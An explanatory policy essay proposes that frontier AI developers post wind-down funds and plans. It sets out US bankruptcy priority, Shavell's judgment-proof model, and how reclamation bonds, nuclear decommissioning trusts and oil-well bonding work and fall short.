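# Requiring wind-down funds and plans before deploying frontier AI systems

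## Why an AI developer may not pay for its own shutdown

Mines, oil wells and nuclear plants are expensive to close, and governments often make their owners show, before or during operation, that the money for closing exists. A wind-down requirement would put the same duty on companies that run the most capable AI models. Each company would have to write a plan for ending its service (a wind-down plan) and back it with money or a guarantee that its ordinary creditors cannot reach (a wind-down fund).

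Wind-down requirements are meant for a company that runs out of cash while millions of people still use its model. Character.AI, a chatbot company with millions of users (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*), filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Somebody then has to shut the system down safely, which means stopping the model, cancelling its access to other people's computers, and locking away or deleting the files that make it run. Somebody also has to warn users, let them take their data, and keep the service going for a while (the run-off period) so that they can move elsewhere. If the system has caused an incident, such as a break-in or a mass of corrupted records, somebody has to find and repair the damage, possibly long after the staff have left.

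The costs of safe shutdown and user transition come due whenever a service ends, while incident cleanup may never be needed, or may cost more than the company was ever worth.

### What there is to shut down

A frontier AI system is a product or service that runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer trains it by having a computer adjust these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output. Training is expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. The work involved in a shutdown therefore depends a good deal on where the copies are.

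With a hosted service, the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers reach the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can switch the model off in an afternoon. If the developer becomes insolvent, the danger is that the service will shut down too early. The cloud bill goes unpaid, the servers stop, and businesses that built the model into their own products lose access without warning. The weights still exist after the service ends, and someone has to keep them secure.

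Once a developer releases a model's weights for download, it cannot shut the model down, because copies run on machines it doesn't know about and can keep running after the company closes. A fund could still pay for support, such as warnings about newly found flaws, corrected versions, and a person to respond when users report harm.

AI agents pose a separate problem because they act as well as answer. They log in to a customer's accounts, send mail, edit code and place orders. An agent holds passwords and access keys to other people's systems, and may have unfinished jobs in many of them. Shutting down the model leaves the credentials in place and the jobs unfinished. Agents can run on hosted models or open weights, and in either case dealing with what they leave behind adds to the work of winding down the model itself.

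### How bankruptcy ranks the claims

When a company cannot pay all its creditors, bankruptcy law determines who is paid first. US law matters most here because most frontier developers outside China are American. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022), a lender who took collateral (a legal right to particular property if the borrower defaults) generally collects in full from the sale of that property before unsecured creditors receive any of the proceeds. Several ranks of priority claims, including certain taxes, come next, followed by ordinary unsecured creditors. Each rank must be paid in full before the next receives anything. If the money runs out partway through a rank, its members share what is left in proportion to their claims.

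Suppose a bankrupt AI company's assets sell for $300m, and all of them are collateral for a $250m bank loan. The bank takes $250m, and bankruptcy costs, back pay and taxes take another $20m. That leaves $30m for suppliers, customers and people with damages claims. If their unsecured claims total $600m, each collects five cents on the dollar.

That order of payment has no rank for keeping the servers on until the hospitals have moved. A wind-down duty is a claim only if a contract or a law gives someone the right to enforce it. Even then, it will often rank with unsecured claims, and lenders will contest any money spent on it before they are paid. A wind-down budget in the company's own bank account does not help, because it is part of the bankruptcy "estate", the pool from which creditors collect. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, notes that the estate includes virtually every legal or equitable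 interest the debtor has on the day of filing. Money in a properly drafted trust generally stays outside the estate, as does an outside guarantor's promise to pay.

The weights are also part of the pool and may be its most valuable asset. The trustee who runs a liquidation has to raise as much as possible for creditors, but safe shutdown may call for deleting the weights or restricting who can buy them. Courts have barely begun to deal with such assets. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an alert from another law firm, Baker Donelson, notes that the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle, the 2025 case of Builder.ai's parent company, was largely about alleged fraud and settled little about weights. The alert also notes that companies in distress have often cut their security spending and staff. Such cuts are risky because weights can be copied in minutes.

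Legislators can give cleanup costs higher priority in insolvency, as Canada has. *The Mess We're In* (Schaaf, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises law professor Anna Lund's account of how Canadian insolvency law puts environmental cleanup costs ahead of all other creditors' claims, with the contaminated land and the land next to it as security. This has had little practical effect because such land is often worth little and oil companies usually lease it. Canada's Supreme Court went further in its 2019 Redwater decision. On Lund's account, a regulator who orders a cleanup is enforcing a public duty rather than collecting a debt, so the order survives the bankruptcy. But priority helps only if there is something to collect. First claim on an AI company could also be worth little if its engineers have left and a cloud provider owns its chips.

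The effect on users depends on the kind of bankruptcy. In a reorganisation under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the company keeps operating while it works out a plan to repay part of its debts. It can also end burdensome contracts and leases, according to the federal judiciary's guide, U.S. Courts' *Process*. A long commitment to serve customers at low prices might be one of these. A company that builds on somebody else's model has a further problem. Baker Donelson notes that in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a bankrupt company may be unable to keep a non-transferable licence, even for its own continued use, unless the licensor agrees.

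The company can instead sell the business as a whole, often free of the old lenders' claims on it, and then distribute the proceeds. The buyer may continue the service on terms it chooses. In a liquidation, usually under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over, sells the assets and divides the cash among creditors. Unlike a person's debts, a company's debts are not forgiven in Chapter 7. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the company normally dissolves, so the remaining debts are worth little to creditors.

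### The judgment-proof problem

The prospect of an empty estate also affects a company's decisions years earlier, when it is still healthy. Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay what a court might order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000, because $30,000 is all it can lose.

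In Shavell's model a firm chooses a level of care, which costs *x*. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as care rises. An accident causes a loss *L*, and the firm has assets *y*. Society does best when the firm picks the *x* that minimises

*x + p(x) · L*

Under strict liability, where the firm must pay for any harm it causes however careful it was, a firm that is neutral about risk minimises something else:

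*x + p(x) · min(y, L)*

A firm whose assets exceed the possible loss from an accident counts the same loss as society does when deciding how much care to take. If its assets are smaller than the possible loss, it counts less of that loss than society does and takes too little care.

In a footnote, Shavell describes an electric utility worth $200m whose nuclear plant could cause $1bn of harm. To illustrate the size of the gap, suppose an AI company is also worth $200m and its system has a 10 percent chance of causing a $1bn loss, which a $20m precaution would cut to 5 percent. The probabilities and the cost of the precaution are made up.

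| | Society | Firm with $200m |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $1bn | $200m |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $100m | $20m |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $50m | $10m |
| Saving from the precaution | $50m | $10m |
| Cost of the precaution | $20m | $20m |
| Net result | gain of $30m | loss of $10m |

The firm declines to pay for the precaution even if its managers are neither reckless nor dishonest, because it would have to own at least $400m for the precaution to pay for itself.

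The same arithmetic applies to the decision to launch. Without the precaution, the firm faces $20m in expected liability, so it will launch any product it expects to earn more profit than that, even though the expected harm is $100m. Shavell treats this as a separate problem from careless operation, and one that safety regulation does not solve, because a firm that follows the safety rules still does not pay for the remaining harm.

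The incentive to take precautions also depends on the liability standard. Under the negligence rule, a firm owes damages only if it skipped a precaution that it should have taken. Spending the $20m would then eliminate the company's whole expected bill of $20m, whereas under strict liability it would eliminate only half. The company would therefore break even with assets of $200m instead of $400m. Shavell finds more generally that negligence makes the problem milder, but a firm with few enough assets still skips the precaution.

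Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, depends on the size of the loss. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, tested them in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) against a liability of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would absorb it, but that insolvency was entirely plausible for many of the startups, since their assets were mostly software, brand and staff. Software and brands can be hard to sell when a firm defaults, and staff in California can easily leave for a rival. Trout's financial data date from mid-2025 and the largest startups have since grown far bigger, so the finding now fits smaller developers better than the leaders. It also fits many firms that sell products built on AI. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*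 (2026) describes the problem as particularly acute among sellers of AI legal services, who are often early-stage companies with limited funds. A large enough catastrophe would exceed anybody's means. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

Trout ends up doubting that judgment-proofness is the main problem with the industry's incentives. Shavell's model counts only the money a firm has today and leaves out its future profits and everything else it would hate to lose. Trout's intuition is that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash against a major accident. That is a fair point about a thriving company, but it is much weaker for the failing companies that wind-down funds are meant for, because they have few future profits left to protect.

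### Paying for the cleanup and changing behaviour

If a secured fund holds $50m in trust for shutdown and user transition, the money is available when the company fails, even if its managers never thought about either. Having the money is most of what these two duties require, because the costs arise however careful the developer has been.

Setting money aside for victims does not by itself make a developer more careful. If the firm with $200m in the earlier example must pay a flat $25m levy into a common fund for victims, they are better off, but the firm becomes slightly less careful. It owes the levy whether or not it takes the precaution, and it then has only $175m left to lose, so the precaution saves it $8.75m instead of $10m.

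Now suppose the firm's owners must instead deposit a further $300m, which they get back only if the system closes without an incident. This condition raises the amount at stake to $500m, so the precaution saves $25m and costs $20m, and the firm takes it.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) showed that insurance can make a firm either more or less careful. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, a fairly priced $1bn policy costs $100m without the precaution and $50m with it, so the firm will spend $20m on the precaution to save $50m. If the insurer can't see this and charges the same regardless, the precaution saves the firm nothing, and full cover leaves it less careful than it would have been with its own $200m at risk. A fund or policy meant to improve conduct therefore needs an outsider who can judge how safely a developer works.

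More security is not always better. In his earlier paper, Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A rule requiring operators to own $2 million in assets would exclude some who would have been willing to pay the $100,000. For this reason, the best asset requirement in the 2005 model is always smaller than the full harm.

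### The law as of December 2026

No known AI law, bill or detailed proposal would require a developer to set aside money for winding down a frontier model.

The frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to provide information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that modest bills close to existing industry practice have passed, while the most demanding ones have made little progress. A requirement to set aside wind-down funds would be among the more demanding proposals.

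Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add a good deal of inspection. According to PolicyRisk, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, undergo annual independent audits, and report on new models. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes stolen weights and loss of control, both of which could happen at a collapsing company. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that it covers any developer who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties once a developer has $50m in revenue and has spent $1bn on AI development over three years. Those thresholds measure size, so a company that has spent $1bn and has $50m in revenue would meet them even though it could easily run out of money.

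Other initiatives in Washington work through courts or licences. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described in September a Senate draft that would create a duty of care and let the government stop unsafe models. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Liability is subject to Shavell's problem, since it disciplines a company only up to the amount it can pay.

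The working examples of funded closure come from outside frontier AI: cleanup bonds for mines and wells, resolution plans for banks, and decommissioning bonds for data centres, which cover the building but not the model. Anyone proposing funded closure for frontier AI has to argue from these examples.

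## How cleanup bonds for mines and wells work

Before a company can strip-mine coal in the United States, it must guarantee the cost of repairing the land. Congress made this a national rule in the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, which governs the process from the first plan until the guarantee is fully released. The regulator is usually a state agency, and otherwise the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE). The repair work, called reclamation, consists mostly of refilling the pit, regrading the land, replacing the topsoil and getting plants to grow on it. The guarantee is called a reclamation bond, whether it is cash or someone's promise to pay.

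### The life of a bond

The company submits a reclamation plan with its permit application, in enough detail for the regulator to check it against the legal standards. It also submits an estimate of the cost. The regulator then sets the bond amount. OSMRE's *Handbook for Calculation of Reclamation Bond Amounts* (2020) tells staff to calculate the cost independently and to consider the company's estimate without relying on it.

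Under the U.S. Code's *Performance bonds* section, which contains the 1977 bonding rules, a company whose application has been approved must file a bond before the regulator issues its permit. The bond is payable to the state or the federal government. It must cover the regulator's cost of finishing the plan itself, and it must be at least $10,000 for a permit. This gives the regulator strong leverage, because the company cannot start mining until it files the bond. Oregon's mining regulator, DOGAMI, also issues no operating permit without security, according to its *FAQ Reclamation Securities* (2022).

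A company can bond a large mine in stages, covering the first section of land at the start and adding to the bond before it disturbs the next. According to OSMRE's *Reclamation Bonds*, regulators keep bond documents in vaults, fireproof safes or locked filing cabinets because anyone holding certain certificates of deposit could cash them.

The regulator reviews the bond amount midway through the permit term, at renewal, and whenever the company changes its plans, and it can also do so at other times. If the remaining cleanup has become more expensive, the company must post more security. If a new technique or a smaller mine has made it cheaper, the regulator can reduce the bond. But to get money back for work it has already done, the company must apply for a release, and the regulator inspects the site before deciding.

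The regulator releases the bond in three phases. The company can apply for part of it once it has refilled and regraded the pit and controlled the drainage. It can apply for more after replacing the topsoil and establishing plants. The regulator keeps the last part until the plants have met the required standard and a waiting period of several years has passed. At each of the first two releases, the regulator recalculates the cost of the remaining work and keeps enough to pay for it. If a $10m bond covers a site that still needs $4m of work after regrading, the company can get $6m back.

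If the company abandons the site, the regulator declares the bond forfeit, claims the money from whoever holds or guaranteed it, and hires a contractor to do the cleanup. If the company used a surety bond, the outside firm that issued it (the surety) may offer to do the work instead of paying. If the regulator agrees, the surety must meet every requirement of the permit, including years of tending the new plants. Forfeiture is slow, so OSMRE tells its estimators to assume that the pits will have flooded by the time the contractor arrives.

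### How regulators estimate the cost

OSMRE's estimators calculate the cost of repairing the site as if the company disappeared when that cost was at its highest. They assume that the company's machines are gone too, so a contractor would have to bring its own, pay its staff and make a profit. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) also requires estimates for mines on its land to be based on the cost of hiring a third-party contractor.

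The table uses OSMRE's method to calculate a $10m bond for a mine of 90 to 700 acres. The rates for project management, overhead and normal profit are OSMRE's, and the inflation rate comes from its worked example. The cost of the direct work and the rates for mobilisation, contingency and redesign are invented.

| Item | Rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work, mostly earthmoving | | $6.69m |
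| Inflation over five years | 10.79% | $0.72m |
| Moving equipment to and from the site (mobilisation) | 2% | $0.15m |
| Contingency | 5% | $0.37m |
| Redesigning the plan for the site as found | 3% | $0.22m |
| Project management | 5% | $0.37m |
| Contractor's overhead | 13% | $0.96m |
| Contractor's profit | 7% | $0.52m |
| **Bond** | | **$10.0m** |

The rates below the inflation line apply to the direct cost after inflation, $7.41m. About a third of this bond covers things other than the direct work at today's prices. That share is smaller in an example from Canadian Mining Journal's *Reclamation costs for a mill and waste rock pile*, where $7.3m of work becomes an $8.5m bond after adding mobilisation and administration.

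OSMRE's inflation example divides a construction cost index for July 2018 (222.9) by the same index for July 2013 (201.2). The estimator can then assume that prices will rise at the same rate over the next five years. If they rise faster, the bond falls short until the next review. An estimator can also leave inflation out of the initial estimate and update the bond on a fixed schedule. This works only if the regulator keeps to the schedule and the company can still pay.

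The contingency line covers surprises within the planned job, such as storm damage to an abandoned site. It doesn't cover problems that nobody expected when the plan was approved. For example, some mines start to leak acidic water that needs treatment for many years, and OSMRE leaves this cost out of the first bond unless the approved plan includes it. Once the leak appears, the regulator must order the company to post more security, but by then the company may have no money. An AI incident would raise a similar problem, because a developer can list the steps of a shutdown in advance but not the damage an accident would cause.

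Regulators disagree about whether to reduce a bond by salvage value, the money that leftover equipment might fetch. OSMRE allows no credit for it, because nobody can predict what will still be on the site after a forfeiture. *The 50 States of Solar Decommissioning* (Lindemann, 2026) reports that a 2025 Maryland law requires certain community solar projects to post a surety bond of up to 125 percent of the estimated decommissioning cost after subtracting salvage value, with a review every five years. OSMRE's rule seems safer where a failing owner or its lenders can remove the valuable items before a forfeiture.

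### Percentile estimates

A single cost estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is. For offshore oil and gas, the US government has enough records of finished jobs to estimate a range. Operators must report what they spend on closing wells and removing platforms. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) uses those reports to calculate P50, P70 and P90 estimates, which it publishes in its *Decommissioning Cost Estimates Online Query*. A P70 estimate has a 70 percent chance of covering the whole job.

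In an invented example, ten similar platforms cost $6m, $7m, $8m, $8m, $9m, $10m, $12m, $14m, $19m and $30m to remove. Five of the ten cost $9m or less, so the P50 estimate is $9m.

| Bond set at | Bond per platform | Platforms that cost more | Total shortfall if all ten owners default |
|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | $9m | 5 | $40m |
| P70 | $12m | 3 | $27m |
| P90 | $19m | 1 | $11m |

P50, the middle estimate, is well below the average cost of $12.3m here because the $30m job pulls the average up. The regulator also cannot use surplus security from cheap jobs to cover expensive ones, since each bond secures only its own platform. Raising the bond from P50 to P70 would cut the total shortfall by $13m, but the ten owners would have to provide $30m more security between them.

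The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) uses these estimates to set the security for offshore leases. Its 2024 rule uses P70, but BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) proposed P50 in March. The percentile affects only the security, so the operator owes the full cleanup cost either way. In July, the Interior Department merged BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026).

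Estimating cost percentiles requires a good number of comparable past jobs. Offshore's *Review of analytical models can help operators properly determine well P&A costs* notes that BSEE publishes percentile estimates for deepwater wells in the Gulf but only single estimates for floating platforms. BSEE doesn't disclose its methods, but the article suggests that the agency uses single estimates where comparable jobs are too few or their costs vary too much. There is no known public record of what it costs to close frontier AI services, so an AI regulator would have to start with single estimates and collect the actual costs as services close.

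### What the regulator holds when the operator fails

An accurate estimate of cleanup costs helps little if nobody pays them. Regulators accept several kinds of financial assurance, and the differences between them matter mainly once the operator fails.

| Instrument | What happens when the operator fails | Cost to the operator | Risk left with the public | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
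| Cash or trust fund | The regulator or trustee spends money already set aside | The full sum, tied up for years | Any cost above the balance | The estimate was too low, or the fund had not filled up |
| Letter of credit | A bank pays on the regulator's demand | A yearly fee, and often less room to borrow | Any cost above the letter, and the bank's solvency | It expires before the regulator draws on it |
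| Surety bond | The surety pays or does the work, then bills the operator | A yearly premium, sometimes collateral | Any cost above the bond, and the surety's solvency | The surety disputes the claim or cannot pay |
| Parent guarantee | The parent company pays | Very little | The parent's solvency | Parent and subsidiary fail together |
| Self-bond | The regulator has only the operator's own promise | Very little | Up to the whole cost | The operator goes bankrupt |
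| Pooled industry fund | The pool adds to the operator's own, smaller bond | A small bond and regular fees | Any shortfall in the pool | Several members fail at once |

A surety bond differs from insurance in that the operator remains responsible for the bill. Before issuing a bond, the surety examines the company's credit, experience and net worth. It may demand collateral, and often has the company sign an agreement to repay anything the surety pays out. OSMRE explains that the premium is a percentage of the bond and does not depend on the risk of a claim, so a surety that doubts a company protects itself mainly by asking for collateral or turning the company away. Once a surety has issued a coal bond, it cannot cancel coverage of disturbed land, even if the company goes bankrupt or stops paying the premium.

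The $10m mine from the earlier table shows why companies prefer sureties. Suppose the bond stays at its full amount for 20 years. A cash deposit earns 4 percent a year, but the company could have earned 10 percent by investing the money in its own business, so the deposit costs 6 percent a year. The surety charges 2 percent and asks for no collateral. Ignoring compounding, the deposit costs 120 percent of the bond amount over the 20 years, and the surety costs 40 percent. All these figures are invented.

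| | Cash deposit | Surety bond |
|---|---|---|
| Payment on the first day | $10m | $0.2m |
| Yearly cost | $0.6m in lost earnings | $0.2m in premiums |
| Cost over 20 years | $12m | $4m |
| Returned after successful reclamation | $10m | Nothing |
| Available to the regulator after a default | $10m | $10m, if the surety can pay |

If the surety required $4m in collateral on the same terms as the cash deposit, the yearly cost would rise to $0.44m, still less than the cash deposit would cost. If the cleanup cost $14m, either the bond or the cash deposit would leave the regulator $4m short.

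Cash deposits and surety bonds give a company in trouble different incentives. Suppose the company could do the cleanup for $8m, less than a contractor would charge, because its machines are already there. If it has deposited $10m in cash, it gets that money back by finishing the cleanup and loses it by abandoning the site, so it is $2m better off finishing. If it has a surety bond instead, it can abandon the site and leave the surety to pay $10m and seek repayment. If the company has only $3m left, the surety can recover no more than that, so the company will probably abandon the site. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, except that the surety bears the loss instead of the public.

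A company with $10m locked up in a cash deposit may be unable to find the $8m for cleanup. Staged release helps, since the company can recover part of its deposit after the heaviest earthmoving and use it to pay for the remaining work.

Letters of credit and surety bonds can expire if the issuer declines to renew them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses this in *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, its rule on paying to dismantle reactors. The issuer must give at least 90 days' notice if it does not intend to renew. The plant's owner then has 30 days to find an acceptable replacement. If the owner doesn't, the issuer must pay the full amount into the decommissioning trust before the guarantee expires, without proof that the owner has defaulted. A wind-down rule for AI could copy this clause almost word for word.

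Parent guarantees and self-bonds depend on financial tests. A coal company that wants to bond itself needs a tangible net worth of at least $10m and US fixed assets of at least $20m. It must also have a credit rating of A or better, or meet certain financial ratios. Some states refuse self-bonds even from companies that meet these requirements. Their caution is reasonable, because a company can pass the test and later fail, which is when the regulator needs the money. The NRC will not let a company guarantee its own decommissioning costs if another company holds a majority of its voting stock.

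The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) applies a similar test to offshore leases. Under its 2024 rule, a company posts no additional security if it has an investment-grade credit rating, or oil and gas reserves worth at least three times the cost of closing the facilities that produce them.

In a pooled fund, companies cover part of one another's risk. Each member usually posts a bond at a flat rate per acre and pays a yearly fee based on its acreage or the coal it mines. Suppose each member posts $3m against a $10m cleanup and the pool holds $40m. The pool can cover the remaining $7m for five failed members, but if a collapse in coal prices bankrupts ten, it needs $70m and is $30m short. Federal rules require a pool to have enough money for all sites in default at any time, which is hard to guarantee when its members sell the same product in the same market. A pool of AI developers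 that depended on the same investors would have the same weakness.

### Nuclear funds that build up over time

Dismantling a nuclear plant costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the owner may not have to do it for decades. The NRC therefore lets some owners save up while the plant runs. The owner must still have a funding arrangement in place before the plant starts operating, such as a trust or a parent-company guarantee, according to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50 Decommissioning*.

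The minimum amount comes from a formula based on the type and size of the reactor. For a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, with a thermal power *P* of between 1,200 and 3,400 megawatts, the minimum in millions of January 1986 dollars is

*75 + 0.0088 · P*

A 3,000-megawatt reactor therefore needs $101.4m in 1986 money. Each year the owner multiplies this by at least

*0.65 · L + 0.13 · E + 0.22 · B*

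where *L*, *E* and *B* are the increases in the costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste. If labour costs had tripled since 1986, energy costs had doubled and burial costs had risen tenfold (invented figures), the multiplier would be 4.41 and the minimum about $447m. Burial would account for half of the multiplier despite its small weight.

The NRC's formula for reactor dismantling funds leaves out the removal of spent fuel and of most structures that are not radioactive. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC does not regard the result as the actual cost of dismantling any particular plant. The formula is meant to secure most of the money early. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to allow design-specific estimates for certain new reactors, because it had devised the formula for large ones. An AI regulator could likewise use a formula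 to set a minimum before anyone has a reliable estimate for a particular system.

Money for decommissioning a reactor must be held in an account that the owner does not control, with a trustee or other manager that a state or federal agency supervises. If the owner is not a regulated utility, the fund may not buy the securities of companies that own or operate reactors, including the owner's shares, apart from small indirect holdings. This keeps the fund from collapsing along with the industry. Before decommissioning begins, anyone who wants to withdraw money for more than administrative costs must give the NRC 30 working days' notice, and the NRC can block the payment by objecting. The separate account and the notice rule guard against an owner raiding the fund when it runs short of cash.

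Owners report to the NRC on each fund at least every two years, and every year once a plant is within five years of closing. About five years before the expected closure, they must also submit a preliminary cost estimate that reflects current conditions. The inspector general's *Audit of the NRC's Oversight of the Adequacy of Decommissioning Trust Funds* put the average fund at about $619m in December 2020. NRC staff concluded in the *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* that owners were meeting the funding requirements, counting future investment earnings.

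Saving up works well only if the plant runs for as long as its owner expects. Suppose the owner of the 3,000-megawatt reactor saves towards the $447m over 40 years and earns 2 percent a year above inflation, the most the NRC normally lets owners assume. The owner has to pay in about $7.4m a year. If the plant closes after ten years, the fund holds about $81m, or 18 percent of the target. The NRC can speed up the payments, but only while the owner has money to make them.

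It also allows owners to rely on gradual saving alone only if they can recover the cost through regulated electricity prices or through a charge that customers cannot avoid. Other owners must pay the full amount in advance or provide a guarantee for the amount not yet saved.

An AI developer has no captive customers and could fail within a few years. If it saved on the reactor's schedule, its fund would hold about 3 percent of the target after two years. A failed Iowa bill on renewable energy projects, which Lindemann also describes, would have left a similar gap, because the required security started at 5 percent of the cost and reached 100 percent only in the fifteenth year. For an AI developer, the NRC's combination of a growing fund and an outside guarantee for the rest would be much safer than gradual saving alone.

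## Why required bonds fall short of cleanup costs

Coal regulators calculate each bond from the cost of repairing the mine it covers. For oil and gas wells on federal land, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) starts from a fixed minimum, and its staff can ask for more. For over 60 years the minimum was $10,000 for all the wells on one lease, or $25,000 for all of a company's wells in a state. The BLM raised these amounts to $150,000 and $500,000 in 2024. In June 2026 it proposed returning to the old minimums.

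### One bond for any number of wells

When a well stops producing, its operator must plug it, remove the equipment and restore the land. When the BLM proposed the higher minimums in 2023, it estimated that this work costs $71,000 on average and as much as $200,000 for some wells. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog that opposes the return to lower bonds, reports these estimates in its fact sheet *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026).

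Suppose a company has 100 wells in one state and each will cost $70,000 to clean up, for a total of $7m. The table shows how much of the cleanup cost a minimum statewide bond would cover for this company and for one with only ten wells.

| Minimum statewide bond | Bond per well, 100 wells | Share of the bill, 10 wells | Share of the bill, 100 wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 (set in 1951, proposed again in 2026) | $250 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
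| $309,561 (the 1951 minimum in 2025 dollars) | $3,096 | 44% | 4% |
| $500,000 (set in 2024) | $5,000 | 71% | 7% |

The middle row shows what Taxpayers for Common Sense calculates the minimum bond would have become if the government had raised it with inflation. The bond would have been twelve times larger and would have covered much more of the ten-well company's cleanup. It would still have left 96 percent of the larger company's bill unpaid, because the same bond covers any number of wells. A company that drills its 101st well adds $70,000 to its eventual cleanup bill without raising its minimum bond.

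Wells have also become deeper, which usually makes them cost more to plug. The average depth rose from about 3,700 feet in 1950 to more than 6,000 feet in 2008. By the time Davis (2023) reviewed the $10,000 lease minimum, it no longer covered even routine site restoration.

Until 2024, a company could cover all its wells in the country with one bond of at least $150,000. Taxpayers for Common Sense cites 2024 BLM figures showing that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and provided $671 a well, less than 1 percent of the average cost of cleaning one up. That works out to about $198,000 a bond, somewhat more than the minimum.

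Bureau of Land Management (BLM) staff always had the power to require larger bonds. Yet in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 82 percent of the bonds were at the minimum. In 2023 the BLM held about $425m in bonds for 110,000 wells, or $3,873 a well, which is about 5 percent of the average cleanup cost.

State bond requirements are little better. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bond amounts in 13 states with what those states had spent to plug orphaned wells, which have no solvent owner. In 11 of them, the required bonds would not cover the average plugging cost.

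The 2024 increase fixed the problem for some companies. Taxpayers for Common Sense calculates from Interior Department data that the wells under the median statewide bond would cost $497,000 to clean up, almost exactly the new minimum. But the average is $4.7m, because a few companies have a great many wells. At $71,000 a well, the median bond covers seven wells and the average bond covers 66. An AI rule that set one sum for every developer could fall short in the same way, since a service with 50 million users will generally cost more to close than one with 50,000.

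### The proposal to restore the old minimums

The Bureau of Land Management's *Interior Advances Revisions to Oil and Gas Leasing and Waste Prevention Rules*, which announced the June plan, describes the government as "ending" the $500,000 requirement, but the plan was legally only a proposal. Comments closed on August 24, 2026, and the next day KFGO's *Interior's oil rule changes silence landowners, put land at risk, groups say* (2026) still described the changes as proposed. The BLM does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so the 2024 minimums should still apply.

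The timing was awkward because companies had until June 2026 to bring their existing statewide bonds up to $500,000, and they have until June 2027 to do the same for lease bonds. If the old minimums return, a company that has already posted the larger amount could ask for a reduction, and the BLM would review its wells before deciding. The agency is also asking whether to bring back nationwide bonds, again with a minimum of $150,000, though it acknowledges in its notice that abolishing them helped staff fit bond amounts to local conditions.

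Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that a return to the old bonds would leave taxpayers exposed to about $6.2bn. It multiplies the 91,935 producing wells on federal land by $71,000 and subtracts the bonds the BLM would hold at the 2023 average of $3,873 a well. This assumes every company abandons every well, so the likely loss is much smaller and depends on which companies fail and how many old wells they own.

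Some of the loss would fall on people who own neither the wells nor the oil. KFGO describes a North Dakota farmer who owns the surface of his land while the federal government owns the minerals underneath, a common arrangement in the West. *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned* (Bolster, 2026) reports that Wyoming ranchers have also objected to the lower minimums.

The Mineral Leasing Act requires an "adequate" bond but lets the BLM decide how much is adequate, so the agency could raise the statewide minimum twentyfold in 2024 and propose reversing that increase two years later.

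### Exemptions for offshore companies

For offshore oil and gas, the shortfall comes mostly from exemptions. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) can demand security on top of a basic bond, and it expected its 2024 rule to bring in an additional $6.9bn. In March 2026, BOEM proposed weakening the rule before it had required any company to provide security under it.

It would base the security on P50 cost estimates instead of P70. It would also exempt companies with a credit rating of at least BB-, instead of BBB-. BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating on Standard & Poor's scale, and BB- is three steps below it, in the range investors call speculative or junk. Finally, it would require no additional security from the current owner if any former owner still liable for the cleanup has a rating of BB- or better.

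The table applies these changes to a platform with a P50 estimate of $9m and a P70 estimate of $12m. The companies are invented, and none has enough oil and gas reserves to qualify for an exemption that way.

| Current owner's rating | Former owner's rating | Additional security, 2024 rule | Additional security, 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | No former owner | None | None |
| BB | No former owner | $12m | None |
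| B | No former owner | $12m | $9m |
| B | A | $12m | None |

In this example, using the lower percentile reduces the required security by a quarter, and either exemption removes it entirely. BOEM estimates that the whole package would reduce the industry's financial burden by about $6.2bn.

If an exempt company's rating later falls below the threshold, the regulator has to demand security just when lenders have become more wary of the company. Under the 2024 rule, the regulator demands it when the company slips to BB+ and can probably still find a surety. Under the proposal, the regulator would not demand it until the company fell to B+, when a surety might want full collateral or refuse. This problem would be worse under an AI rule that exempted developers with a high rating or market value, because a young technology company's finances can change within months.

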